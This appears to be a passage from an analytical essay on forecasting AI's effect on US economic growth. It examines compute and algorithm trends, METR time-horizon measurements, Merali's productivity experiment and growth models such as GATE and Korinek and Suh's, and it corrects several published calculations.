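Better algorithms also let developers get more out of the same compute. Korinek and McKelvey use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds a year, which is equivalent to tripling compute. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute itself, this multiplies "effective compute" by 15 each year. The estimate for algorithms is less reliable than the one for compute, because it predates the reasoning models that now lead most tests and because researchers have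 to infer it from models' performance. They can often estimate compute from the number of chips and the training time.

AI could also speed up algorithmic progress by doing AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explains most of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster could use the finding to include a faster scenario, but it's thin support for doubling the rate for a whole decade.

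A shortage of data could slow the growth in AI capability, because models learn from text that people wrote and the supply is limited. Developers can generate unlimited practice problems in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers, but they can't do this for most other kinds of work.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR's series is easier to relate to work, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

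1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

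GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

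According to the newsletter Understanding AI, horizons rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

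The doubling time of the task length AI can handle matters more than the current level. METR's first dataset showed a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). A work year is about 50 work weeks, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes about 5.6 doublings. AI would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubles every seven months.

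So far, extrapolating the slower rate has been less accurate than extrapolating the faster one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by November the best models had reached roughly 40.

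Individual time-horizon estimates are rough. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the version of the test METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Extrapolation depends mostly on the doubling time, so these errors affect it less.

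A more serious problem is that equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The increase in task length from GPT-4 to o1 fell mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably overstates how much AI improved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units. If so, any claim that AI is improving "exponentially" depends partly on the measure used.

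### Spending on AI and how much AI it buys

Korinek and McKelvey estimate US spending on AI computing by converting the power that data centers use into hours of chip time, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. Their estimates are $37 billion for 2023, $90 billion for 2024 and $219 billion for 2025, an increase of over 140% a year.

They calculate revenue from spending, so their revenue figures follow the same path. They assume that AI services bring in 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them, which gives $164 billion in 2025, including a value for chatbots that people use for free. A forecaster needs companies' reported sales, not this series, to check whether customers' payments are keeping up with investment.

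The money also buys far more each year. For inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, the calculation goes like this:

1. For a model of given ability, the price per token (roughly a word fragment) falls 97% a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens.
2. Models use about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year. A dollar therefore buys about 35 ÷ 2.2 = 16 times as much useful output.
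3. Spending on inference grows 2.4 times, so total output grows about 2.4 × 16 = 39 times.

Output from training grows only about ninefold. Combining the two, AI output adjusted for quality grew by almost 2,300% in both 2024 and 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", as if all AI activity took place on an island that imported electricity and labor and sold its services to everyone else. The island's GDP was $251 billion in 2025, about as much as US passenger airlines' revenue. It grew by about 145% in dollars and 2,600% after adjusting for quality.

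The dollar figure is more relevant to national output because spending determines AI's weight in the total. In 2024, inference cost about $45 billion. The same amount of AI would have cost less than $3 billion in 2025, so the price fall saved users about $42 billion, or 0.14% of GDP. Nobody would have bought all of 2025's inference at 2024 prices, so valuing it at those prices, which gives $1.7 trillion or nearly 6% of GDP, overstates the gain. Most of the 39-fold increase in use went to things that weren't worth paying for before.

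The true benefit is somewhere between those extremes, and probably much closer to the low one. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound is 2 extra percentage points of GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if every improvement in AI passed straight into final goods and services. They don't think official growth figures are currently off by nearly that much. Businesses buy much of this AI to produce other things, and a law firm that gets 16 times as much AI for its money doesn't produce 16 times as much legal advice.

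The 2,300% growth in capacity mostly measures potential for now, but it could matter more later. Korinek and McKelvey argue that if AI became a close substitute for workers, sellers could set its price relative to wages instead of last year's model. Prices might then fall more slowly, and growth in capacity would add more directly to GDP.

Growth in spending has to slow well before 2031, because the country can't spend its whole income on computing. When it slows depends on profits. A company that saves $3 for every $1 it spends on AI will keep buying it, but investors will stop paying for data centers after several years of losses.

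### The 2% trend

Jones observes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. A forecaster can also extrapolate this trend, which would make income per person 22% higher in 2036 than in 2026. The series has a far longer record than the others, and it already reflects slow adoption, regulation and every other delay that new technologies have faced.

Extrapolating the growth trend has two weaknesses. First, it can't separate AI's contribution from what would have happened anyway. Aging populations could pull growth down, for example, while AI pushes it up. Second, how steady growth looks depends on where the series starts. World output grew much more slowly for most of history, so someone in 1800 who extended the longest available record would have missed the industrial revolution. A long trend is good evidence that growth won't change suddenly in an ordinary decade,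 but it is weaker evidence about whether this decade is ordinary.

### Merali's experiment with 13 models

To measure how much faster people work as AI models improve, Merali had each participant work either without AI or with one of 13 models. Most studies of AI tools instead compare workers who have one model with workers who have none. Merali's participants were more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online. About 90% of applicants failed the screening, and nearly 80% of those who passed had at least three years' experience.

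The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. They included revising a report on a company's expansion, analyzing an experiment, comparing vendor contracts and making project charts. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experts graded it at least 5 out of 7.

With AI, base pay per minute rose by 81%, and the average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The reduction was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, and 4.8% for tasks that required other software, though the smaller reduction could be due to chance. It is also poor evidence about today's agents, because participants used a chatbot without tools.

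The link to compute is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% reduction in time, but chance could easily produce a difference that size (p ≈ 0.31). Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement to compute and 44% to algorithms, but that split is no more certain than the compute estimate. The evidence for the 8% yearly improvement is stronger (p ≈ 0.04), though he dates the group without AI to November 2022 for this analysis. If the regression includes that group, part of the 8% comes from having AI at all.

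The 81% figure also calls for caution because Merali reports an average time of about 26 minutes across participants and about 25 minutes for those without AI, which is hard to reconcile with a large fall in average time. Averaging pay per minute may explain the discrepancy. For example, if two people are paid $15 each and both take 20 minutes, their average pay is $0.75 a minute. If one instead takes 5 minutes and the other 35, their average time is still 20 minutes, but their average pay per minute rises to $1.71.

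On the analysis and writing tasks, people working with AI scored about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they used, even though the models' own answers improved by half a point for every tenfold increase in compute and the best scored above 6. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. A forecast based on capability would not account for this, although firms could respond by letting the strongest models work alone.

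### Checking the 20% projection

Merali puts his results into Acemoglu's formula. He starts with workers who are 1.81 times as productive with AI, cuts the time per task by 8% a year for five years, and gets 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75, a productivity gain of 175%. He then multiplies the exposed share of work, this gain and labor's share of costs:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

The formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%, but the 175% figure is a gain in output per hour. Someone who writes 2.75 reports in the time one used to take spends 36% as long on each, so the saving is 64%. Using 64% in the formula gives a total of 7.2%.

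Merali also uses the fifth year to represent the whole decade, but the ten-year gain depends on productivity at the end of the decade. By year ten his trend implies a saving of 76%, which raises the gain to 8.6%. He assumes that people use AI for all exposed work because it is cheap to run, and so leaves out the share of exposed work for which AI is used, which Acemoglu's formula sets at 23%.

| Calculation | Gain over ten years |
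|---|---|
| Merali's projection | 19.9% |
| 64% cost saving instead of a 175% output gain | 7.2% |
| The same, with 23% adoption | 1.7% |
| 76% saving in year ten, with full adoption | 8.6% |
| 76% saving in year ten, with 23% adoption | 2.0% |
| 76% saving in year ten, with 50% adoption | 4.3% |

Measuring the 64% saving with logarithms gives 11.5% with full adoption, still far below 20%. This method assumes that firms do much more of whatever gets cheaper.

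Aghion and Bunel's 50% seems a better guess for ten years from now than 23%, so 4.3%, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, is a reasonable reading of Merali's results. This estimate doesn't depend much on the doubtful 81% starting gain. Dropping that gain and keeping only ten years of 8% improvements lowers the estimate to 3.2%.

### From a benchmark to a job

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. It measures how long tasks take people who are new to the project, and they are slower than the staff who normally do the work. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define.

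Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. A 46% success rate puts the 50% horizon for this research work at around three hours at most, less than a tenth of the work-week horizon in METR's tests.

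*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates even larger gaps. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those on real work at Google. These multiples are uncertain, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI capability, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own warning.

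A fixed gap between benchmark tasks and real work would only push back the forecast's dates. If real tasks are 13 times as hard as benchmark tasks of the same length, AI needs 3.7 more doublings, which at 3.6 months each takes just over a year. A growing gap is a much bigger problem, because the benchmark's growth rate would then be too high for real work. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but this kind of comparison would do the most to settle whether METR's series can support an economic forecast.

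Forecasters also tend to choose a trend, and the period it covers, after seeing the data. METR's series became famous because it rose so steadily, while benchmarks that show little change attract less attention. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures. The best fit for these measures used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. A forecaster can limit this problem by recording the series, the period and the expected value in advance, as Cotra did, and by showing the result for both the older and the newer growth rate.

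The measures in Epoch AI's comparison mostly cover coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers to problems, which works less well when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

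Most jobs mix both kinds of work. Suppose an analyst spends 60% of her time cleaning data and writing code, and 40% deciding which questions to ask and persuading managers to act on the answers. If AI makes the first part instant and doesn't help with the second, she gets 2.5 times as much done, and further progress on coding benchmarks wouldn't increase that.

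## Turning a capability trend into a growth rate

Trend extrapolation needs a growth model to get from AI capability to GDP. The simplest one combines capital and labor:

output = technology × capital^0.4 × labor^0.6

The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labor. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32). The next doubling of capital also adds 32%, but it costs twice as much. In a bakery with ten bakers, the fifth oven is a big help and the fiftieth is almost useless, because nobody is free to use it. Because of these diminishing returns, rich countries can't keep growing quickly just by buying more equipment.

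If machines could do everything the bakers do, each new oven could come with a machine to run it. A shortage of workers would no longer limit output, and the formula would become

output = technology × capital

Doubling capital now doubles output every time. This is called the AK model, because economists write A for technology and K for capital.

### Full automation with ordinary saving

When output is proportional to capital, both grow at the same rate:

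growth = saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that goes into new capital. The capital-output ratio is the value of all capital divided by a year's output, and depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. With a saving rate of 25%, a ratio of 3.5 and depreciation of 5%, growth is 0.25 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05 = 2.1% a year.

Machines could take over all human work and the economy might still grow by only about 2% a year. Growth would no longer depend on inventions or extra workers, but it would be far below the 30% a year that forecasters usually define as explosive. At 30%, the world economy would double every two to three years, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls unprecedented even for poor countries catching up with rich ones.

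To reach 30%, the economy must save much more, or its capital must produce much more per dollar:

| Saving rate | Capital-output ratio | Depreciation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | 3.5 | 5% | 24% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 20% | 30% |

Saving alone isn't enough, since even an economy that consumed nothing would grow by only 24%. The last row has higher depreciation because AI chips go out of date much faster than buildings.

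People would have a good reason to save more. If there is $3.50 of capital for each dollar of annual income, and capital earns 40% of income, its owners now get 40 cents a year on that $3.50, a return of 11%. If machines did all the work, the owners would get the whole dollar, a return of 29%.

The capital-output ratio could also fall a lot if AI workers are cheap. For example, an AI worker that runs on $30,000 of chips and does $60,000 of work a year has a ratio of 0.5. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the number of digital workers would grow by double-digit percentages a year if computing cost no more than it does now and an AI worker needed about as much computing as a human brain does. The article says the amount needed is very uncertain.

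A forecaster shouldn't apply the ratio of 0.5 to the whole economy, because AI workers need power stations and buildings, and robots for physical work. Their work also becomes less valuable as firms add more of them. If doubling the number of AI accountants halves the value of each one's work, the ratio for AI accountants rises from 0.5 to 1.

### Korinek and Suh's 18%

Korinek and Suh put a capability trend into a model of this kind. They divide work into tasks much smaller than O*NET's, such as planning a lecture or noticing that a student looks confused, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but needs far more computing than adding up numbers. In the model, machines at any date can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount rises exponentially, like the compute trend.

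The resulting growth rate depends on how many tasks are far beyond what machines can do now. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, there is an endless supply of harder tasks, machines start doing 1% of the remaining ones each year, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the two scenarios with full automation, task difficulty has a maximum because the human brain's computing power is limited. Machines reach that maximum in 20 years in one scenario and 5 in the other.

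Those dates are inputs to the model. Korinek and Suh chose the range from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AI could match people at everything within 5 to 20 years, and shaped the distribution of tasks to fit that range. Nobody has measured how much computing every human task needs, so the dates can't be derived from the compute trend alone.

The 18% growth rate comes from the same arithmetic as before. After full automation, capital is worth two years of output, 10% of it wears out each year, and people save 56% of output:

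0.56 ÷ 2 − 0.10 = 18%

Nearly all the extra growth after full automation depends on the saving rate more than doubling. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply saving of about a quarter of output in the business-as-usual scenario, with a capital-output ratio of 2.2. If saving stayed at 25% after full automation, growth would be only 0.25 ÷ 2 − 0.10 = 2.5%. Saving more than doubles in the model because capital earns 40% a year after depreciation. For comparison, China's saving rate peaked at about half of GDP around 2010.

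A newer model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde supports this reading. EconoTimes reports that the model puts annual growth at 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds (*Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). A forecaster who uses a full-automation model should therefore report the saving rate along with the growth rate.

The 18% is also the rate at which growth settles once workers are no longer scarce. It isn't an average over the 20 years before full automation, so it doesn't belong in a ten-year forecast unless automation comes much sooner.

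But growth can take off before machines can do every task. With Korinek and Suh's starting capital, the turning point comes when machines can do about 82% of tasks. There aren't enough machines to do all the tasks they're capable of, so people do some of them too. An extra machine is then as useful as an extra worker, and returns to capital stop diminishing. The turning point moves higher as firms build more machines.

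Another of their scenarios may fit better if AI masters office work long before physical work. Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Around year nine, the economy has enough machines that workers become scarce again, and further growth depends on slower progress in automating the remaining tasks. Extrapolating from the boom years would therefore greatly overestimate later growth.

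Korinek and Suh also consider land, minerals and other inputs in fixed supply. If these earn 10% of income, doubling capital raises output by 87% instead of 100%. With saving still at 56%, growth would fall from 18% to about 12% after a tenfold increase in capital and to about 8% after a hundredfold increase, and would eventually stop. But if resources are this easy to replace with capital, they wouldn't prevent a decade of very fast growth.

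### How GATE gets to 30%

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the forerunner of this approach, linked computing power, the share of tasks AI can do, and investment in AI. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's version, more compute for training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, while more compute for running AI provides more digital workers for the tasks it can already do.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with GATE's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. This surprised even GATE's developers.

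The formula for free tasks shows how partial automation can have such a large effect. If 30% of tasks become almost free, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and all workers move to the remaining tasks, output roughly doubles (0.7^−2 = 2.04). If this happens over four years, growth is about 20% a year. Over twenty years, the same automation adds 3.6% a year. Growth is fast at this stage because a one-time gain arrives within a few years, though these figures ignore the time it takes to build the machines.

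The gain also depends on whether the people whose work AI takes over find other work. If they never do, the gain in this example falls from 104% to 43%, or about 9% a year over four years. GATE's users can choose between these two extremes.

Some of GATE's other assumptions also favor fast growth. A single planner makes every investment decision for the good of the whole economy and, in the default version, knows in advance how AI will develop. Real investors don't know that, and investment is more moderate when GATE's optional uncertainty setting is turned on. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and treats the list of tasks as fixed, although people may find new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.

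The model includes some limits, such as the cost of expanding capital quickly, energy shortages and the heat that huge amounts of computing would release. It leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which makes its results too low, but only by a percentage point or two a year. A few years' difference in how quickly firms adopt AI would affect the results much more.

Even GATE's lead author doubts that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years, so the model's default result is more useful for testing which assumptions produce explosive growth than as a central forecast.

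### When research speeds itself up

So far, technology has stayed the same while machines multiplied. AI could also improve technology by doing research. A common way to model this is

productivity growth = c × research effort ÷ productivity^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If that rate is 2% a year, β is about 2.7. Each 1% rise in productivity makes the next 1% take about 2.7% more research.

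When people do the research, better technology doesn't directly create more researchers, so growth depends on how quickly the number of researchers rises. That can't outpace population growth forever. AI could change this because companies can copy it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the ability to copy AI as one of three reasons to expect explosive growth, along with how quickly the AI workforce could expand and the burst of output from automating many tasks in a short period.

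The equation implies that growth is proportional to productivity^(f − β), where f is the percentage by which research effort rises when productivity rises by 1%. Growth slows as productivity rises if f is smaller than β. If f is larger, growth keeps accelerating until output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity, though real limits would stop the acceleration before then.

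Suppose AI does all the research on making AI software more efficient, using a fixed number of chips. The first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, after which the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and infinitely many doublings would fit within 48 months. If each doubling needs three times as much research, progress slows down, with the second taking 18 months and the third 27.

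The number of researchers may be the wrong measure, though. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. A member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team guessed that Gemini would progress perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. If twice as many AI researchers get only 20% more done because they are waiting for chips, the 12-month doubling in the favorable example is followed by one of 15 months, then one of nearly 19. More efficient software also reduces the computing power some experiments need, which would offset part of the slowdown.

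Davidson and colleagues extend this condition to their network of research sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback between sectors and the extra research funding from higher output together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that, in the model, automating 13% of tasks is enough to produce explosive growth if automation spreads equally across all sectors, including research. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in hardware than in other fields.

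The 13% threshold looks very low compared with past automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year since 1950, or 13% about every eight years. None of those periods led to runaway growth. Davidson and colleagues could reply that most of this automation was in production rather than research, or that the 13% has to come on top of the usual pace. Both replies are plausible, but either would make the threshold harder to reach than it sounds.

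In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the research effect is tiny by comparison, at well under 1% by 2030. Korinek worked on both models, and the gap comes mainly from what each includes. Davidson and colleagues reach a singularity in six years when software research is fully automated from the start, while the other model stops at 2030 and leaves out some of the feedback loops.

For a ten-year forecast, the safer central assumption seems to be that AI's effect on research will be small but growing. Feedback is most believable in software research, where AI can already do much of the work and test the results quickly. But software is a small part of GDP, and better software raises output elsewhere only once firms use it to do other tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that even if AI automates much of the search for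 ideas across all research, essential tasks that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and that ordinary growth models can turn this into double-digit growth. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. They argue that double-digit growth would require all of the following:

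1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively.

They also recommend choosing a future level of income and working out the growth rate needed to reach it. For people to be ten times as rich in 15 years, or a hundred times as rich in 30, income per person would have to grow 16.6% a year. This is a good way to catch careless forecasts, but it can't show that a high forecast is wrong. US income per person has grown 2% a year for 150 years, and the resulting almost twentyfold rise would also have sounded absurd at the start.

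The case against fast automation is strong, because most firms still use AI for little of their work, and physical work has barely started to change. Believers in explosive growth can reply that automation doesn't have to be complete, since growth in GATE passes 20% with 30% of tasks automated. Besiroglu adds in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that countries catching up with richer ones have often had double-digit growth. Their growth shows that an economy can build factories and move workers at that pace, but not that new inventions can arrive that quickly, because these countries could copy existing technology. On timing, Moll and Imas have the better argument, since GATE's result still requires firms to automate nearly a third of all work within a few years.

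As in the Baumol effect, spending could shift away from what AI produces. People may want a human nurse or teacher, some jobs may be too messy to automate, and physical inputs such as land may stay scarce. The best reply is that investment could make up much of the economy during a boom, and investors buy chips and robots rather than services such as haircuts. If investment were 56% of output and grew by 30% a year while consumption grew by 3%, GDP would grow by 18%. That could last for some years, but investors build machines because they expect someone to eventually buy the output. Scarce land and minerals would hold back investment as well as consumption.

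The writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that workers are also the customers, so an economy that automates their jobs must eventually decline. His conclusion is too strong, because money that firms don't pay in wages goes to their owners, who can spend or invest it. Governments could also tax some of it and pay it to people who have lost their jobs. The risk is that owners hold on to the money and firms cancel investment because they expect weak sales. Growth models like GATE leave out this risk by assuming that a planner puts all saving to use.

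Cyberattacks would have to be very damaging to prevent double-digit growth by themselves. If AI would otherwise raise output by 15% in a year, an attack that cost 3% of GDP would still leave growth at about 12%, and some of the loss would be temporary. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Repeated attacks would do more harm if they also slowed adoption by leading hospitals, banks and power companies to keep AI away from important systems.

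Of the conditions for double-digit growth that Moll and Imas list, explosive progress in technology is the least clearly necessary. Korinek and Suh get 18% growth with technology held constant, because machines do all the work and people save more than half of output. Research feedback matters more when automation is incomplete, as in the model of Davidson and colleagues. Faster research can therefore make up for some missing automation, and vice versa. Moll and Imas's list is a good guide to what could go wrong, but not every item on it is necessary.

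Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the pace of automation and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people intend. They concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. This is compatible with much of what Moll and Imas write, since explosive growth can be possible and still unlikely within 15 years.

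A list like this lowers a forecast because the probabilities multiply. If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. They aren't independent, because AI that can do most research would probably also automate other work faster. If the 70% figures were right, the chance of all five would therefore be higher than 17%.

Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on Moll's view in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, their side is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%, so they could consider it a good bet and still think they will probably lose.

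## Finding which assumptions separate the forecasts

A forecast of 0.07 percentage points a year and a forecast of 30% growth look too far apart to compare, but the same few inputs can describe both. Korinek and colleagues use such a set of inputs for their three scenarios of the US economy in 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which only show where different assumptions lead. Their basic formula closely resembles Acemoglu's:

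TFP gain ≈ labor's share of income × affected tasks × diffusion share × log gain per task

Affected tasks replace task exposure, and the log gain is the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI increases the work a dollar buys. If AI lets an insurer process 2.2 claims for what one used to cost, the log gain is 0.8 and the cost saving is 55%.

### Putting a trend extrapolation into the formula

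A bottom-up forecaster already has these inputs, but someone who extrapolates a trend has to work them out from the extended series and the growth model.

When compared at the same level of automation, the two methods' growth forecasts can be closer than their headline numbers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AI will do 30% of tasks.

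If AI did all cognitive work for free by 2036, tasks that now account for about 37% of spending would become free, because cognitive occupations have 62% of US jobs and labor earns 60% of income. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and if all displaced workers found equally productive work, TFP would be 2.6 times as high, a gain of about 10% a year. If firms could also get all the capital they wanted at today's returns, GDP would be seven times as high, which is growth of about 22% a year. A forecaster who expects growth to average 30% for ten years must therefore expect something more than free cognitive work, such as capable robots or much faster invention.

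### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and then separate:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (the product) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log gain per task | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
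| The same gain as a cost saving | 26% to 36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Automation share | 50% to 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The automation share is the fraction of AI's work that it does in place of a person, and it stays constant within each scenario. Korinek and colleagues based the low value on how people use Claude now. People hand over the whole task in about half of conversations in the chat app and three-quarters of use through other companies' software.

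In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%, close to the full model's 3.1%.

The starting figure of 1.4% is probably too low. Korinek and colleagues chose a diffusion share of 10% because 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, and those firms used it for few tasks. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of US work hours in 2024. People still do much of the work in an assisted hour, so the 1.4% and 3.35% figures don't measure quite the same thing. Starting at 3% wouldn't change the results for 2030, since the 2030 inputs are assumptions, but it would make them easier to reach. The substantial scenario would need AI use to rise fourfold instead of almost ninefold.

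### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In each scenario, the GDP gain is more than twice the TFP gain because firms also use more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so this adds about 5.5% to output (0.4 × 13.8%). Adding the 3.1% rise in TFP brings the increase to 8.6%. Higher unemployment reduces the final GDP gain to 8.3%.

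The usual conversion, dividing the TFP gain by labor's share, would give only 5.2%. That works only if capital grows as fast as output, but here it grows faster because AI replaces people. For example, if AI reviews contracts alone instead of helping a lawyer review them, chips and electricity replace her time, and she moves to another job that also needs equipment.

The automation share doesn't appear in the TFP formula, because a cost saving counts the same whether or not a person is still involved, but it matters a lot for GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' simplified equations, the substantial scenario's TFP gain raises GDP by about 5% if AI only assists workers, and by about 9% if it replaces them for three-quarters of the work. Two forecasters can therefore agree on TFP but publish quite different GDP figures because they assume different automation shares.

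The GDP gain also depends on how much capital investors supply. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the gross return on capital rises by 1%, the capital stock grows by 3%:

| Rise in capital for a 1% rise in its return | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% |
| 3% (main assumption) | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% |

They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than 3%. They chose 3% because AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance with money from around the world and build in a year or two.

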